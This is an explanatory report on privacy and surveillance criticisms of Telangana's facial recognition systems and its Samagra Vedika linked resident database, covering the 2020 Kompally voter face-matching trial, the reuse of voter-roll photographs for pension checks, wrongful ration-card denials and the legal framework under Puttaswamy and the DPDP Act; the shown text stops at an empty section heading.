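# Privacy and surveillance criticisms of Telangana's AI and facial recognition programs

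## What has Telangana built, and which laws apply to it?

Telangana is a state in southern India that Parliament separated from Andhra Pradesh in June 2014. Its capital, Hyderabad, is one of the country's main software centres, and successive state governments have been keen to use software in public administration. They have introduced several facial recognition systems, which compare a photograph of a face with stored photographs and score how alike they are, and a database that combines different departments' records on the same resident. Critics, above all the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights organisation in New Delhi, object that much of this has no legal basis and few safeguards. Officials respond that the systems stop fraud, help the police and respect privacy.

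### Two ways of matching a face

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it performs verification, or one-to-one matching. The software compares the face in front of the camera with the one face the owner enrolled. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a collection of photographs to find out who an unknown face belongs to, as when a shop's door camera compares every customer with a file of known shoplifters.

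Verification and identification both produce a similarity score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match. A higher threshold rejects more true matches, while a lower one mistakes more people for someone else. In verification, a wrong rejection hurts a rightful claimant, such as a pensioner whose face has aged since her stored photograph was taken and who must then prove in some other way that she is alive. A wrong match can let an impostor through at the treasury's expense. In identification, a wrong match can hurt someone who never claimed anything, such as a passer-by whom the police stop because the software matched him to a similar face in the file.

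The number of wrong matches also grows with the number of photographs searched. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, an impostor has a one in 100,000 chance of passing verification, which makes only one comparison. A search of a million photographs makes a million comparisons, so it would produce about ten wrong candidates on average for a face that is not in the file. An accuracy figure from a verification trial is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a police search, even if both use the same software.

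### The systems

Telangana's civilian systems mostly verify people's identities. By 2020 the state was using Real Time Digital Authentication of Identity (RTDAI), in which a pensioner takes a selfie and software compares it with a photograph the government already holds. In January 2020 the Telangana State Election Commission (TSEC), which runs local elections, tried face matching on voters at polling stations. The state's higher-education council adopted face matching the same year for students applying online to degree colleges, as did the transport authority for people seeking licence services from home.

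In August 2018 the state police added a face search to the app that officers carry on their phones, which they use to identify people. In 2023 the education department began taking attendance by facial recognition in government schools. Attendance software can check a pupil's face against a single record or search a class list for a match. The pupils, as children, are in no position to decline.

Samagra Vedika, which the state has developed since about 2016, mainly links records rather than faces. In *Is Telangana the surveillance capital of India*, Identity Week called it Samagram, another of its names, and described it as a way to catch criminals. Departments also use it to check who qualifies for welfare.

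IFF launched Project Panoptic, a public tracker of facial recognition projects across India, in November 2020. Anushka Jain, the lawyer who led it, said press reports of police using the technology on protesters had prompted the work. In 2021 the tracker listed six projects in Telangana, four of them active, as The News Minute reported in *Telangana has the largest number of facial recognition projects in India*. The operators were the state police, the Hyderabad police, TSEC, the higher-education council, the transport authority and Hyderabad airport. According to the same report, the Hyderabad police and the transport authority stored facial data permanently and the other four stored it temporarily.

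That count supports less than the headline suggests. It measures projects, not cameras, searches or people, so a state with one enormous police system could rank below a state with six small ones. A one-off election trial counts the same as a permanent police database. The airport's system, Digi Yatra, belongs to a national scheme for air passengers, not to the state government. The count is also five years old. The election trial had ended before it was made, and the school attendance system came later, so six is not a reliable figure for the number of projects running in Telangana today.

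### The department and its secretary

The police are responsible for their own tools. Most of the civilian work originated in the state's Information Technology, Electronics and Communications Department. Jayesh Ranjan, who joined India's senior civil service, the Indian Administrative Service, in 1992, ran the department for about a decade. Suares (2025) noted in *Ten years on, Telangana's investment poster boy, Jayesh Ranjan, transitions to CMO* that he kept the post when a Congress government replaced the Bharat Rashtra Samithi in December 2023 and transferred many of his colleagues.

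K. T. Rama Rao, then IT minister, declared 2020 the state's Year of AI, and his government published an AI policy framework that June, Telangana Today reported. Ranjan, whose department had to carry out the framework, said in May 2021 that more than 60 programmes had been completed despite the pandemic. He listed "setting standards of ethics in using data" among the framework's concerns, according to Telangana Today's *AI adoption major focus for Telangana* (2021). The state founded the Telangana AI Mission with NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, to put the framework into practice. The department's web page, the Government of Telangana's *Artificial Intelligence*, also lists a centre for the responsible deployment of new technologies, with agriculture and law enforcement as its first subjects.

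By July 2024, Ranjan could point to 52 uses of AI in the state, according to Gupta's *Telangana is Walking the Talk in AI With 52 Use Cases*. One he singled out is a screening app called Mitra. A parent or teacher who suspects a young person of using drugs answers 39 questions about them, and an algorithm estimates the chance that they will become an addict. A wrong result could harm a teenager, but a list of only facial recognition programs would leave Mitra out.

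Ranjan no longer runs any of this. The government moved him to the Chief Minister's Office in April 2025 to head an investment cell, and to urban development that December, as Telangana Today reported. On 28 October 2026 it made him Special Chief Secretary in the EFS&T department, according to IANS's *Telangana transfers 12 IAS officers including Jayesh Ranjan* (2026). Reddy (2026) calls this the environment department in *Telangana govt transfers 12 IAS officers in key departments*. The day before the transfer, Ranjan had confirmed that he was seeking voluntary retirement. He would otherwise retire in September 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jayesh Ranjan Likely to Opt for Voluntary Retirement* (2026). The state's chief secretary, Sanjay Jaju, has also been in charge of the IT department since June 2026. The News Minute covered his appointment as chief secretary in *Sanjay Jaju appointed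 new Chief Secretary of Telangana*.

### What the state promised on privacy

The state has made its general promises in two policy documents. *Telangana's AI Framework* (2020) stated that "Protecting the privacy of citizens of Telangana is of utmost importance" and promised all necessary steps towards the "highest level of transparency". Academics were to lead an ethics committee covering bias, accountability, privacy and safety. Agencies using AI were to train their staff, including on when a human must review decisions that have legal effects for individuals.

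These are sensible commitments, but the wording is weak where it concerns the government. The committee's guidelines were to be "advisory", and the procurement guidelines "may include" encouragement of explainable AI. The firmest obligations fall on private companies that use government data, which must file a compliance report and whose employees must take a course in data ethics. The government also tied its data rules to the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019, which the central government withdrew in 2022. Law enforcement is one of the framework's five focus areas, but facial recognition appears nowhere in it and nothing in it binds the police.

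The follow-up, *AI-Powered Telangana*, came out in September 2024. Ranjan's foreword discusses efficiency, lower costs and local innovation but does not mention privacy. Elsewhere in the plan, the Government of Telangana promises an advisory council whose remit includes "ethical & responsible adoption of AI", privacy protections for a new data exchange, and data "at individual citizen level in compliance with DPDP Act". The DPDP Act is India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, whose main duties were not in force when the government made the promise and still are not. The 2024 plan leaves out police uses, which were a focus area in 2020, and, like the earlier framework, never mentions facial recognition.

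The department may not have held firmly to the earlier talk of procurement guidelines. At a summit in July 2024, Ranjan told startups that the state would give them a first work order, "possibly without any process", with no bids or competition. He meant this to attract startups, and it may be a reasonable offer for a crop-advice app. But for software that identifies people, a tender is one of the few times an official has to write down what accuracy the state requires and who may keep the data.

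### The Puttaswamy test

Policy documents of this kind are not law, which matters a great deal to the critics' case. In August 2017, nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously in *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The state may intrude on that right only if it meets all the conditions of what is now known as the Puttaswamy test.

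There must be a **law**; a department cannot authorise itself by circular. This requirement predates 2017. In *Kharak Singh* (1962), the Supreme Court held that police regulations without a statutory basis were not "law" that could justify night visits to a suspect's home. This is the obvious weak point for facial recognition, because India still has no comprehensive statute on the subject, as Singh argued in *Surveillance without statute*, a column of August 2026. The state can still try to find the power in an older, more general Act.

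The intrusion must serve a **legitimate aim**. Telangana is unlikely to fail this requirement, because finding missing children and preventing people from drawing a dead person's pension are both legitimate aims.

It must be **proportionate**. In its 2018 ruling on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, the Supreme Court majority said that a measure has to be capable of serving its aim, that no less intrusive measure should do the job equally well, and that the harm to the right must not outweigh the gain. The difference between verification and identification matters under this test. A selfie that replaces a pensioner's yearly trip to a government office may well pass, particularly if she can still choose the trip. A search that runs on everyone who walks past a camera is much harder to justify, because nearly all of those people have given the state no reason to look for them.

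Finally, there must be **procedural safeguards** against abuse, such as limits on storage, independent oversight and a way to contest a mistake. This condition comes from Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul's separate opinion, while the other three appear in Justice D.Y. Chandrachud's opinion for four of the nine judges. A government lawyer could use that difference to challenge this condition, but in practice a court weighing proportionality will ask about safeguards anyway.

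NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), a paper on facial recognition from the central government's own policy think tank, also discusses the technology's risks to rights under the heading of Puttaswamy. The Puttaswamy test is already before the Telangana High Court, which issued notices to the state in response to a petition against police facial recognition, according to the OECD's *Telangana High Court Challenges Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022).

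### The data protection law that has mostly not started

A constitutional test requires someone to go to court. Ordinary data protection law would give residents a cheaper remedy, but for most of the period in question India had no such law that covered the government. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act made companies liable for careless handling of sensitive data, including biometrics, but did not cover government departments. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023. Hogan Lovells, in *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*, describes it as the country's first comprehensive data protection law.

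The central government chooses when the Act's sections take effect. It set no dates until November 2025, when it issued detailed rules and a notification, the Government of India's *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025), which brings the Act into force in three stages.

| Start | What begins |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, rule-making powers, a change to the Right to Information Act |
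| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Notice, consent, security, individual rights, penalties, and the exemptions |

(Some lawyers, including those at Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, in *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* (2025), put each date one day later.)

So in December 2026 the Act does not require any Telangana department to tell residents what it does with their faces, ask for their consent, secure the data or correct it. The stage that has just begun covers consent managers, companies through which people will be able to give and withdraw consent. These companies apply for registration to the Data Protection Board, which has no members yet (Rijo, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, 2026). *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (Hindustan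 Times, 2026) reports that a ministry official confirmed the appointments were still open on 14 November.

Section 44(3), one of the few provisions already in force, may work against the critics. It rewrites an exemption in the Right to Information Act, the law under which anyone can demand official records (an RTI request). Officials could previously withhold personal information if it had no bearing on public activity or if disclosure would invade privacy without justification. Now they can withhold any personal information unless a separate public-interest override applies. Contracts and accuracy figures are not personal information, so the change should not block IFF's usual requests, but it gives reluctant officials a broader ground for refusing them.

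From May 2027 the Act will apply to government departments as well as companies, as IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2025) stressed. Parliament left the state a good deal of room, though:

- **State benefits.** Under section 7(b), a government body may process personal data without fresh consent to provide a prescribed subsidy, benefit, service, certificate or licence. It can do so if the person once consented to such processing for any state benefit, or if the data already sits in a state database that the central government has notified. The 2025 rules attach standards on necessity, accuracy, retention and security.
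- **Erasure.** Section 17(4) frees state bodies from the duty to erase data once it has served its purpose, and from requests to erase it.
- **Policing.** Section 17(1)(c) covers processing to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences. It removes notice, consent and the rights of access and correction. Reasonable security remains.
- **Notified agencies.** Under section 17(2)(a) the central government can take a state agency out of the Act entirely, on grounds that include state security and public order.

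Schoolchildren get somewhat more protection on paper. Section 9 will generally require a parent's verifiable consent before anyone processes a child's data. The central government clarified the consent rules in October 2026, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). A government school may be able to avoid the consent requirement if it can treat attendance as part of a state service under section 7.

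The Act will change rather little for the police, even in 2027. Section 17 provides an exemption from data protection duties, but it does not give police the power to collect facial data. A force that relies on it would still have to show a court another law that authorises the search, because Parliament cannot remove the Puttaswamy conditions with an ordinary statute.

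## How did voters' photographs come to be used for face matching?

TSEC tested face matching on one polling day, 22 January 2020, using photographs from the voter rolls. The trial is unusually well documented for an Indian facial recognition project because IFF asked for the records within two days and officials released some of them. More than five years later, an election official confirmed that the state's IT department had been using the voter-roll photographs for another purpose.

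### The trial in Kompally

Four days before Telangana's municipal elections, TSEC announced that it would test the software at ten polling stations in Kompally, a municipality on the edge of Hyderabad. It wanted to stop people from voting under someone else's name. M. Ashok Kumar of TSEC said that impersonation persisted despite photo identity cards, rolls with photographs and the presence of candidates' agents, according to The News Minute's *Telangana govt to use of facial recognition to eliminate bogus voters*. TSEC argued that polling officers have several jobs at once and may not look closely at the picture.

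At each of the ten stations, an extra officer carried a smartphone with an app from Telangana State Technology Services (TSTS), a state-owned company. The officer checked the voter's identity document as usual, photographed the voter and sent the picture to a TSTS server. Software there compared the picture with the photographs that voters on that station's roll had given for their Electoral Photo Identity Cards (EPIC photographs). The app then showed the voter's name and number, and the whole process took less than a minute, according to The Week's *India's first poll using face recognition app conducted peacefully in Telangana* (2020).

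Officials called this verification, but TSEC's own release, which The Week carried, described a match with any one of the station's voters, which is a small one-to-many search. At one wrong match per 100,000 comparisons, an outsider checked against a roll of 1,000 photographs has about a 1 in 100 chance of being wrongly matched. If a woman registered at the station borrowed her neighbour's card, the app would find her own photograph and approve her. The officer would catch her only by noticing that the name on the phone differed from the name on the card, and TSEC had introduced the app because it doubted that busy officers would notice such things.

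TSEC promised voters that a failed match would not stop anyone from voting, because the officer would check the ordinary documents instead. It also promised that TSTS would erase the photographs from the phones and from its own server. Before polling began, TSTS had to give TSEC an undertaking that it would do so.

By their own account, officials kept the first promise. Polling officials told reporters for The News Minute's *Facial recognition used in Telangana booths as pilot, not all voters informed* that the app failed to recognise some people but everyone voted. Several voters said an officer had taken their picture and sent them on without mentioning facial recognition or asking for consent. The stations displayed no notices about it. The Hans India's *Hyderabad* describes voters who were surprised when told about the system, so practice may have differed between booths.

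Asaduddin Owaisi, Hyderabad's member of parliament and leader of the AIMIM party, had demanded the day before that TSEC withdraw the plan. He asked whether voters had consented, which law permitted the technology and what would prevent misuse of the data. In a letter to TSEC quoted in The News Minute's *Facial recognition tech to be used for Municipal polls*, his party also denied that the trial served a legitimate aim. That goes too far, because preventing impersonation is clearly legitimate. But the party also asked why existing checks were inadequate, and TSEC had said only that impersonation was "still noticed", without giving a number of cases with that claim.

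Srinivas Kodali, an independent researcher in Hyderabad who studies government databases, also objected, saying that TSEC should test the software in a closed environment rather than in a real election. The rule on failed matches partly addresses this concern, since nobody's vote depended on the app. But a mock election would have been more informative, because volunteers could have posed as impostors.

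Jayesh Ranjan's department had introduced the underlying software for pensioners. Biometric Update's *Indian states deploy facial recognition for election polls* lists him among the officials at the Year of AI ceremony where the idea of using it in elections first came up. He appears to have made no public statement about the trial, and TSEC and TSTS answered questions about it instead.

### What the two bodies told IFF

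The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) filed RTI requests with both bodies on 24 January and 5 February 2020. It summarised the first replies in *Illegal use of Facial Recognition for Voter Verification in Telangana*, and MediaNama (2020) reported another reply that December.

| Date of reply | Body | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2020 (a letter that TSEC enclosed on 27 February) | TSTS | Average accuracy of 78%; bad lighting and network problems at the weaker stations; all data deleted |
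| 18 February 2020 | TSEC | Article 243-ZA of the Constitution authorises the technology |
| 27 February 2020 | TSEC | No decision on future use |
| 11 March 2020 | TSTS | Accuracy of 94% for pensioners; no bugs |
| Later in 2020 | TSTS | Accuracy of 80% for voters; failures due to the stored photographs; data deleted in 14 days |

The replies also list a cost of 10,200 rupees per station, or 102,000 rupees in all (roughly $1,400 at the time). The authorities had supplied ten new smartphones, and 10,200 rupees is about the price of a cheap one. The figure probably excludes the software, which the state already had.

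TSEC had said before the vote that TSTS would delete the live photographs "immediately after the purpose is fulfilled". The operating procedure that IFF obtained allowed TSTS to keep the data until it had collected its statistics. A letter on 4 February confirming deletion is consistent with TSTS's later figure of 14 days, though neither quite matches what voters were told. TSTS, which held the data, is the only source for its deletion, and IFF's account mentions no log or outside check.

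Article 243-ZA puts the State Election Commission in charge of municipal elections. TSEC can fairly argue that running an election includes checking who is voting, and that no legislature passes a statute for every device in a polling station. IFF replied that a general power is not enough under the Puttaswamy test. IFF has the better argument, because the Article contains no rules on whose faces officials may record, how long they may keep the images or what a voter can do about a mistake. If this general power were enough, TSEC could also take voters' fingerprints or voice recordings.

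IFF concluded that the trial was illegal, though no court has ruled on it. It called for a three-year moratorium on central and state governments' use of facial recognition, with a public consultation in the meantime. Owaisi also called for a moratorium that February. The lack of a statute is a reason for a general pause, since it affects nearly every government project. The accuracy figures are a weaker reason, because poor results in a polling booth are little evidence of how well the technology matches pensioners' selfies.

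### What 78% accuracy means at a polling station

Neither body defined "accuracy" in the replies that IFF describes. The natural reading is that the app recognised 78 of every 100 voters it photographed. Nearly everyone in a polling queue is who they claim to be, so on this reading the app failed to recognise about 22% of genuine voters.

Suppose 1,000 people come to vote and one of them is an impostor. The app wrongly rejects 22% of the 999 genuine voters, or about 220 people. If it also rejects the impostor, the officer has about 221 failed matches, and only one of them (less than half a percent) is fraud. Even at the pensioners' 94% match rate, the app would wrongly reject about 60 genuine voters. Kompally's municipal commissioner said officials tested the app on 7,000 voters, according to The Hans India. At a 22% failure rate, that would mean roughly 1,500 failures in a day.

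An officer who sees a false alarm with every fifth voter will soon stop taking alarms seriously. The rule that protected voters also made it harder to catch impostors, because after a failed match the officer went back to the documents, and an impostor who had reached the camera had already passed the document check. The trial could therefore hardly be both harmless to voters and effective against impostors. IFF's warning that failed matches would deprive people of their right to vote applies to a future system in which the match is compulsory. TSEC hoped for wider use, and Ashok Kumar thought the tool could be "deployed more widely after this trial", according to IAPP.

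The 78% figure also does not measure how often the app would approve the wrong person. To measure that, TSTS would have needed to test the app on people known not to be on the roll.

The Internet Freedom Foundation's second request, published in *RTIs to Telangana State Election Commission & Telangana State Technology Service*, cites an Indian Express report of 3 February 2020 that gave a different success rate, 65 to 86%. In The Week's *Face recognition app yielded 80 accuracy in polls* (2020), officials put it at "up to 80 per cent". These figures may be consistent, since 65 to 86% could be the range across the ten stations, 78% the average, and 80% that average rounded.

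The explanations for the failures are less consistent. TSTS first blamed lighting and networks, and later the quality of the stored photographs. An official told The Week that old photographs were part of the problem and that the result would otherwise have exceeded 90%. But before the trial, officials had claimed that the software could recognise a person across a 20-year span, according to Biometric Update. Voter rolls will also always contain old photographs, so a system for polling stations has to work with them.

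MediaNama reported that TSTS had "no intention to improve" the accuracy rate, though the reply it described was a little narrower. TSTS had found no bugs and therefore had taken no steps to improve accuracy. That is still a poor answer, because software can run as its programmers intended and fail one voter in five.

Later in 2020, TSEC announced that it would try facial recognition in at least 150 booths at Hyderabad's municipal election, one in each ward, according to The News Minute's *Facial recognition to be used in 150 booths for GHMC elections*. It also planned to let some people vote remotely after a face check, then switched to an Aadhaar-based check and later dropped remote voting for logistical reasons, MediaNama reported. Election officials in Uttar Pradesh tried face matching in civic by-elections in 2026, according to Organiser's *Facial recognition in polls could redefine India’s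 elections* (2026).

### From the voter roll to the pension app

TSTS could prepare the Kompally trial quickly because Telangana already had software that compared faces with EPIC photographs. Voters had given those photographs to the Election Commission of India (ECI), the national body that keeps the roll and is separate from TSEC.

In 2015, the ECI started a drive to link voter cards to Aadhaar numbers. In Telangana, officials ran the matching on the State Resident Data Hub, a database on the state government's systems, instead of on ECI servers. Deccan Chronicle's *EPIC Database Used For Facial Recognition* reports Kodali's description of the method. The software compared names, parents' names, birth dates, addresses and photographs. It allowed for spelling differences with Soundex, which groups names that sound alike, and Levenshtein distance, which counts the letter changes needed to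 turn one name into another. When the match score passed a set threshold, officials added the Aadhaar number to the voter's record.

The Supreme Court halted the drive on 11 August 2015, but by then the state already had the voter data on its hub. In April 2018 the state's Chief Electoral Officer, the ECI's top official in Telangana, wrote to the ECI that his office had "supplied/shared" the EPIC database with the hub. The Reporters' Collective, an investigative journalism group, published the letter.

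The IT department built RTDAI, the selfie check for pensioners, in 2019. The software checks that a live person is in front of the camera, that the face matches the EPIC photograph, and that the name and other details match the records. The pensioner supplies a voter ID number, so this is one-to-one verification, unlike the search at Kompally. The licence and college-admission checks that began in 2020 also used RTDAI.

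The state could have offered pensioners the same convenience without the voter roll by asking each of them to enrol a photograph for the purpose, which weakens its position on proportionality. Kodali also argues that the Representation of the People Act of 1950 lets election officers collect roll data "solely for electoral purposes", and that residents who use RTDAI see no consent screen and cannot opt out.

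### The complaint and the invoice

On 28 August 2025 Kodali sent a 75-page complaint to the Chief Electoral Officer, C. Sudarshan Reddy. He asked the election authorities to stop sharing voter data, have outside copies deleted, explain their legal authority and commission an independent inquiry.

His main evidence was a February 2023 presentation by the IT department, which he had found on a government training institute's website. It described how RTDAI used EPIC photographs and included screens from the Kompally trial. According to The News Minute's *Telangana govt under BRS used electoral roll photos for facial recognition*, one screen identifies a woman as a valid voter and shows two different women under "Results from Voter Database". *Voter ID Data Was Used To Build Telangana’s Facial Recognition System* (Rizwan, 2025) describes test results included in the government documents attached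 to the complaint. Good matches scored above 90%, but some pairs of photographs of the same person scored only 34 to 50%. A threshold low enough to accept those pairs would also risk matching photographs of different people.

The complaint also drew on an invoice that another activist, S.Q. Masood, had obtained from the IT department through an RTI request. Masood also brought the court case against police facial recognition. The invoice shows that Posidex Technologies, a Hyderabad software company, billed the state in 2019 for connecting the pension system to "Election Department (EPIC data)" and for work with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, "to compare live photo with EPIC card photo".

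Two Posidex executives gave The Reporters' Collective different accounts. G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, the managing director, said the government owned the project, chose the datasets and ran the application in its own data centre, and that Posidex had "no data access". Venkat Reddy, the chief executive, said that as far as he knew the application did not use ECI data, and that Posidex's small component did not interact with any database.

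The Reporters' Collective considers that the invoice contradicts both men. It clearly contradicts Venkat Reddy, but Rao's answer is harder to dismiss because a contractor can connect two government systems without keeping or browsing the data. The Amazon work remains unexplained. If the comparison ran on Amazon's servers, voters' photographs left the state's data centre, and neither executive addresses that in his published answer.

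Rao had also worked on the government's side, as managing director of TSTS during the Kompally trial, and he explained the technology to reporters on polling day. ADB's *Venkateshwar Rao*, a speaker's biography, lists the Indian Revenue Service and the Telangana government among the Posidex director's former employers. Paperli's *VENKATESHWAR RAO*, which reproduces company-register data, lists the Posidex and TSTS posts under a single director identification number, so they belong to the same man. None of these documents shows that he favoured Posidex while in office. But his assurance about data access is not independent, because he used to speak for the state about the system and now speaks for one of its suppliers.

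### The Chief Electoral Officer's letter

Sudarshan Reddy at first rejected the complaint, telling Deccan Chronicle, "We have not shared any such data." On 9 September he asked the state government for an explanation, and on 23 September 2025 he wrote to ECI headquarters with the results. The Reporters' Collective received a copy and published it.

He confirmed that the ECI had approved the Aadhaar linking in 2015. He wrote that from March 2019 to July 2021 the pension system had used voter data as "base data for demographic / photo comparison". The state had obtained the data through an API, a connection that lets one computer system query another. The Chief Electoral Officer's office had originally provided this access so that MeeSeva centres, the state's public service counters, could print voter cards. The pension system used the data of 216,488 voters. He added that his office had not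 known about this use.

The reporters, not Reddy, used the word "illegally". They also inferred from his letter that the state had kept its 2015 copy, that the ECI had never expressly told it to destroy the data, and that the state went on to use this copy. The last inference fits poorly with the passage they quote, in which Reddy names the card-printing connection as the source. Data seems to have left the voter roll by two routes, a bulk copy in 2015 and a live connection by 2019, and Reddy tied only the live connection to face matching. His dates also rule out a possibility Kodali had raised, that the photographs first reached RTDAI through the Kompally trial, because the pension system was already using them ten months earlier.

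For the pension system, the state used the photographs and details of 216,488 voters, under 1% of Telangana's roughly 28 million registered voters. Indian notation writes this number as 2,16,488, or 2.16 lakh (a lakh is 100,000). Nitin Sethi, the editor of The Reporters' Collective, gave it as 2.16 million in a newsletter, ten times too many. Deccan Chronicle's headline *KCR Misused 2.16L Votes* has the right number but is misleading, since the state did not use people's votes. The figure leaves out the students and licence holders whose faces RTDAI also checked.

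Reddy had asked the state whether private companies had access to the data, but its reply did not address the question. His office's ignorance is believable but a weak defence, because the office had opened the connection and evidently did not monitor what passed through it for more than two years. ECI headquarters may also have had some warning. In February 2020 a TSTS official told the Press Trust of India that the company had informed the ECI about its face-matching app and received no response.

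The ECI had not replied publicly when The Reporters' Collective published the letter, and no inquiry, audit or deletion order has become public since. Kodali complained that Reddy "seemed unbothered to act" on his own findings. Kodali had already sued the ECI in the Telangana High Court over the sharing of voter data, and he told Rizwan that he would go back to court if it did nothing. The use that Reddy described ended in July 2021, and it is unclear what RTDAI has compared faces with since then. The IT department was still presenting EPIC photographs as part of the system in February 2023.

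The ECI now runs its own photograph comparisons in Telangana. *AI helps ECI detect duplicate voters during electoral roll revision in Telangana* (Akula, 2026) reports that the ECI's software has flagged voters with closely matching pictures during the 2026 revision of the rolls, and that local officers check with those voters before removing a duplicate entry. Kodali's objection about purpose is much weaker here, because keeping the roll accurate is an electoral use. A voter could still be wrongly removed if the software makes a false match and the officer's check is careless.

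## Why is the state's linked database of residents disputed, and how did Jayesh Ranjan defend it?

Samagra Vedika, the state's system for linking a resident's records across departments, affects far more people than the face-matching apps. Posidex, the company that connected the pension selfie check to the voter roll, also supplied the software for Samagra Vedika. A voter whose face match failed in Kompally went back to the ordinary document check, but a family can lose its food ration because of a wrong link in Samagra Vedika and may need years to find out why.

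### From separate files to one profile

In 2014, the year Telangana became a state, its government surveyed every household about its members and their circumstances. The results became the basis of Samagra Vedika, the state's linked database of residents, according to HuffPost India's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020). The Hyderabad police got the first version in 2016 to build profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on food-ration cards the same year and extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation that Al Jazeera published.

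By 2019 the system linked around 25 datasets covering crimes, assets, utilities, subsidies, education, taxes and identity, according to Lokmat Times' *Congress accuses TRS Govt of violating privacy of citizens* (2019), citing the central government's Economic Survey. Ranjan put the number at 30 that July. The datasets do not share an ID number, and clerks spell names and addresses differently, so software has to decide which records belong to the same person, a process called entity resolution.

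In a technical study of the system, Amnesty International (2024) described the usual procedure for linking records. The state had more than 380 million records, and comparing every pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons, so the software first sorts broadly similar records into groups and compares only pairs within a group. It scores each pair on name and address, and apparently also on date of birth, phone number and father's name where a database holds them. It treats pairs that score above a threshold as the same person and combines the linked records into one profile. Depending on how it combines them, a single wrong link to a stranger's record can bring in that person's other records too.

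A HuffPost India reporter watched an official use the database. The official typed in the names of a well-known Hyderabad sportsperson and their father, and within seconds had 12 records, including exam details, a passport and four vehicles. A few clicks later the screen showed a family tree that included a sibling whom, the official said, the family had never declared in any government record. The software also links people who share an address, a phone number or an email address. The official said only very senior law-enforcement officers can use the family networks.

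### How a rickshaw puller came to own a car

In 2021, officials refused to renew the family ration card of Bismillah Bee, a garlic peeler in Hyderabad, and her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller who was dying of cancer. Samagra Vedika, the state's linked database, listed him as a car owner, which disqualifies a household. The software had joined his records to those of another man, Syed Hyder Ali.

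Posidex's formula is secret, but comparing the two names shows how such a mistake can happen. Turning "Syed Ali" into "Syed Hyder Ali" requires inserting six characters (five letters and a space). The longer name has 14 characters, so a simple letter-based similarity score would be 1 − 6/14, or 57%. A score based on the share of the shorter name's words that appear in the longer one would be 100%.

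On the letter-based score, a threshold of 50% treats the two men as one person, but 60% keeps them apart. The higher threshold would also fail to match a real car owner to his ration card if the card leaves out his middle name. A father's name or an exact address can settle such cases if both databases contain it.

Officials could overrule the software if they supplied reasons and evidence, which is more work than agreeing with it. The Association for Socio-Economic Empowerment of the Marginalised (ASEEM), a non-profit where the activist S.Q. Masood works, helped Bee trace the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials admitted the software's mistake, then rejected her again on the ground that her family earned too much, which the investigation found to be untrue. The investigation does not establish why officials originally cancelled her card in 2016.

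The card had entitled the household to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when rice cost about 40 rupees a kilogram on the market.

### What Ranjan said in 2018 and 2019

On 19 October 2018, three weeks after the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar but restricted its use, Ranjan emailed Ajay Prakash Sawhney, the top official in the central government's IT ministry. He wrote that there was now an immediate need for "solutions which uses 360-degree view without dependence on Aadhaar", and offered Telangana's system to the central government and other states. HuffPost India, which obtained the email through a Right to Information request, described the system as live tracking of 30 million residents, while Ranjan described it as "record linkages across very large datasets".

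Ranjan may have been looking for a lawful alternative after the Court restricted the use of Aadhaar. But the Court did so to protect privacy, and a profile built from names and addresses can reveal as much as one built from ID numbers. It is also likely to contain more mistakes, because it relies on matching similar names instead of identical numbers.

The central government was planning a similar database, the Social Registry. Manoranjan Kumar, one of its architects, told HuffPost India that he would not introduce such a system until the government had better data security and the courts had more capacity.

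In a public speech in July 2019, Ranjan said that, given one person's name, "I can give his entire digital footprint at about 96% accuracy". He did not specify what the 96% measured, and the possible meanings are very different:

- **People.** If the software gets 96% of people right, it gets 4% wrong. Among 30 million residents that is 1.2 million people.
- **Records.** If each linked record has a 96% chance of belonging to the right person, a profile of 12 records is entirely correct only 61% of the time (0.96 multiplied by itself 12 times), assuming the errors are independent. About 39% of such profiles would contain a stranger's record.
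- **Completeness.** If the software finds 96% of a person's records, the figure reveals nothing about how many of someone else's records it adds.

A name alone also cannot distinguish between several people called Syed Ali. The official who demonstrated the system typed in a father's name as well.

That November, Ranjan told a data science conference that the state was not willing to compromise on privacy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *No compromise on privacy*. He was speaking generally and, as reported, did not mention Samagra Vedika. He gave one example of restraint, saying the state had done very little with health data because of privacy and security concerns.

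### The Congress party's complaint

The Congress party, then in opposition in Telangana, took the July speech as a confession. At a press conference on 6 July 2019, its spokesperson Sravan Dasoju demanded a white paper on the data, the algorithms, the companies involved and whether residents had consented. He also asked what would stop the ruling party from using the data for politics.

In August Dasoju led a delegation to G. Kishan Reddy, the central government's junior home minister, who promised to look into the matter, according to ANI's *MoS Home assures to look into 'violation of privacy' by Telangana govt* (2019). By then the accusations had grown, and Dasoju alleged that the state was tracking personal emails and passwords and that the ruling party had privileged access for the coming municipal elections. Ranjan had said in the speech that banks and phone operators keep records on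 people, but none of his reported remarks support the claim about passwords. The complaint also accused the state of breaking a "Data (Privacy & Protection) Act", which India did not have.

The party asked good questions about consent and access but got no proper answer. Ranjan appears never to have replied publicly to the complaint. The state did deny snooping in general terms, according to Deccan Herald's *Telangana govt denies surveillance, snooping on citizens*. In November, a member of parliament asked the central government whether Telangana had given all its citizens' sensitive data to a private company. The minister's answer, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Foot Print of Citizens in Hands of Private Companies* (2019), discussed only a police case against a different company, IT Grids.

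### Rao's defence

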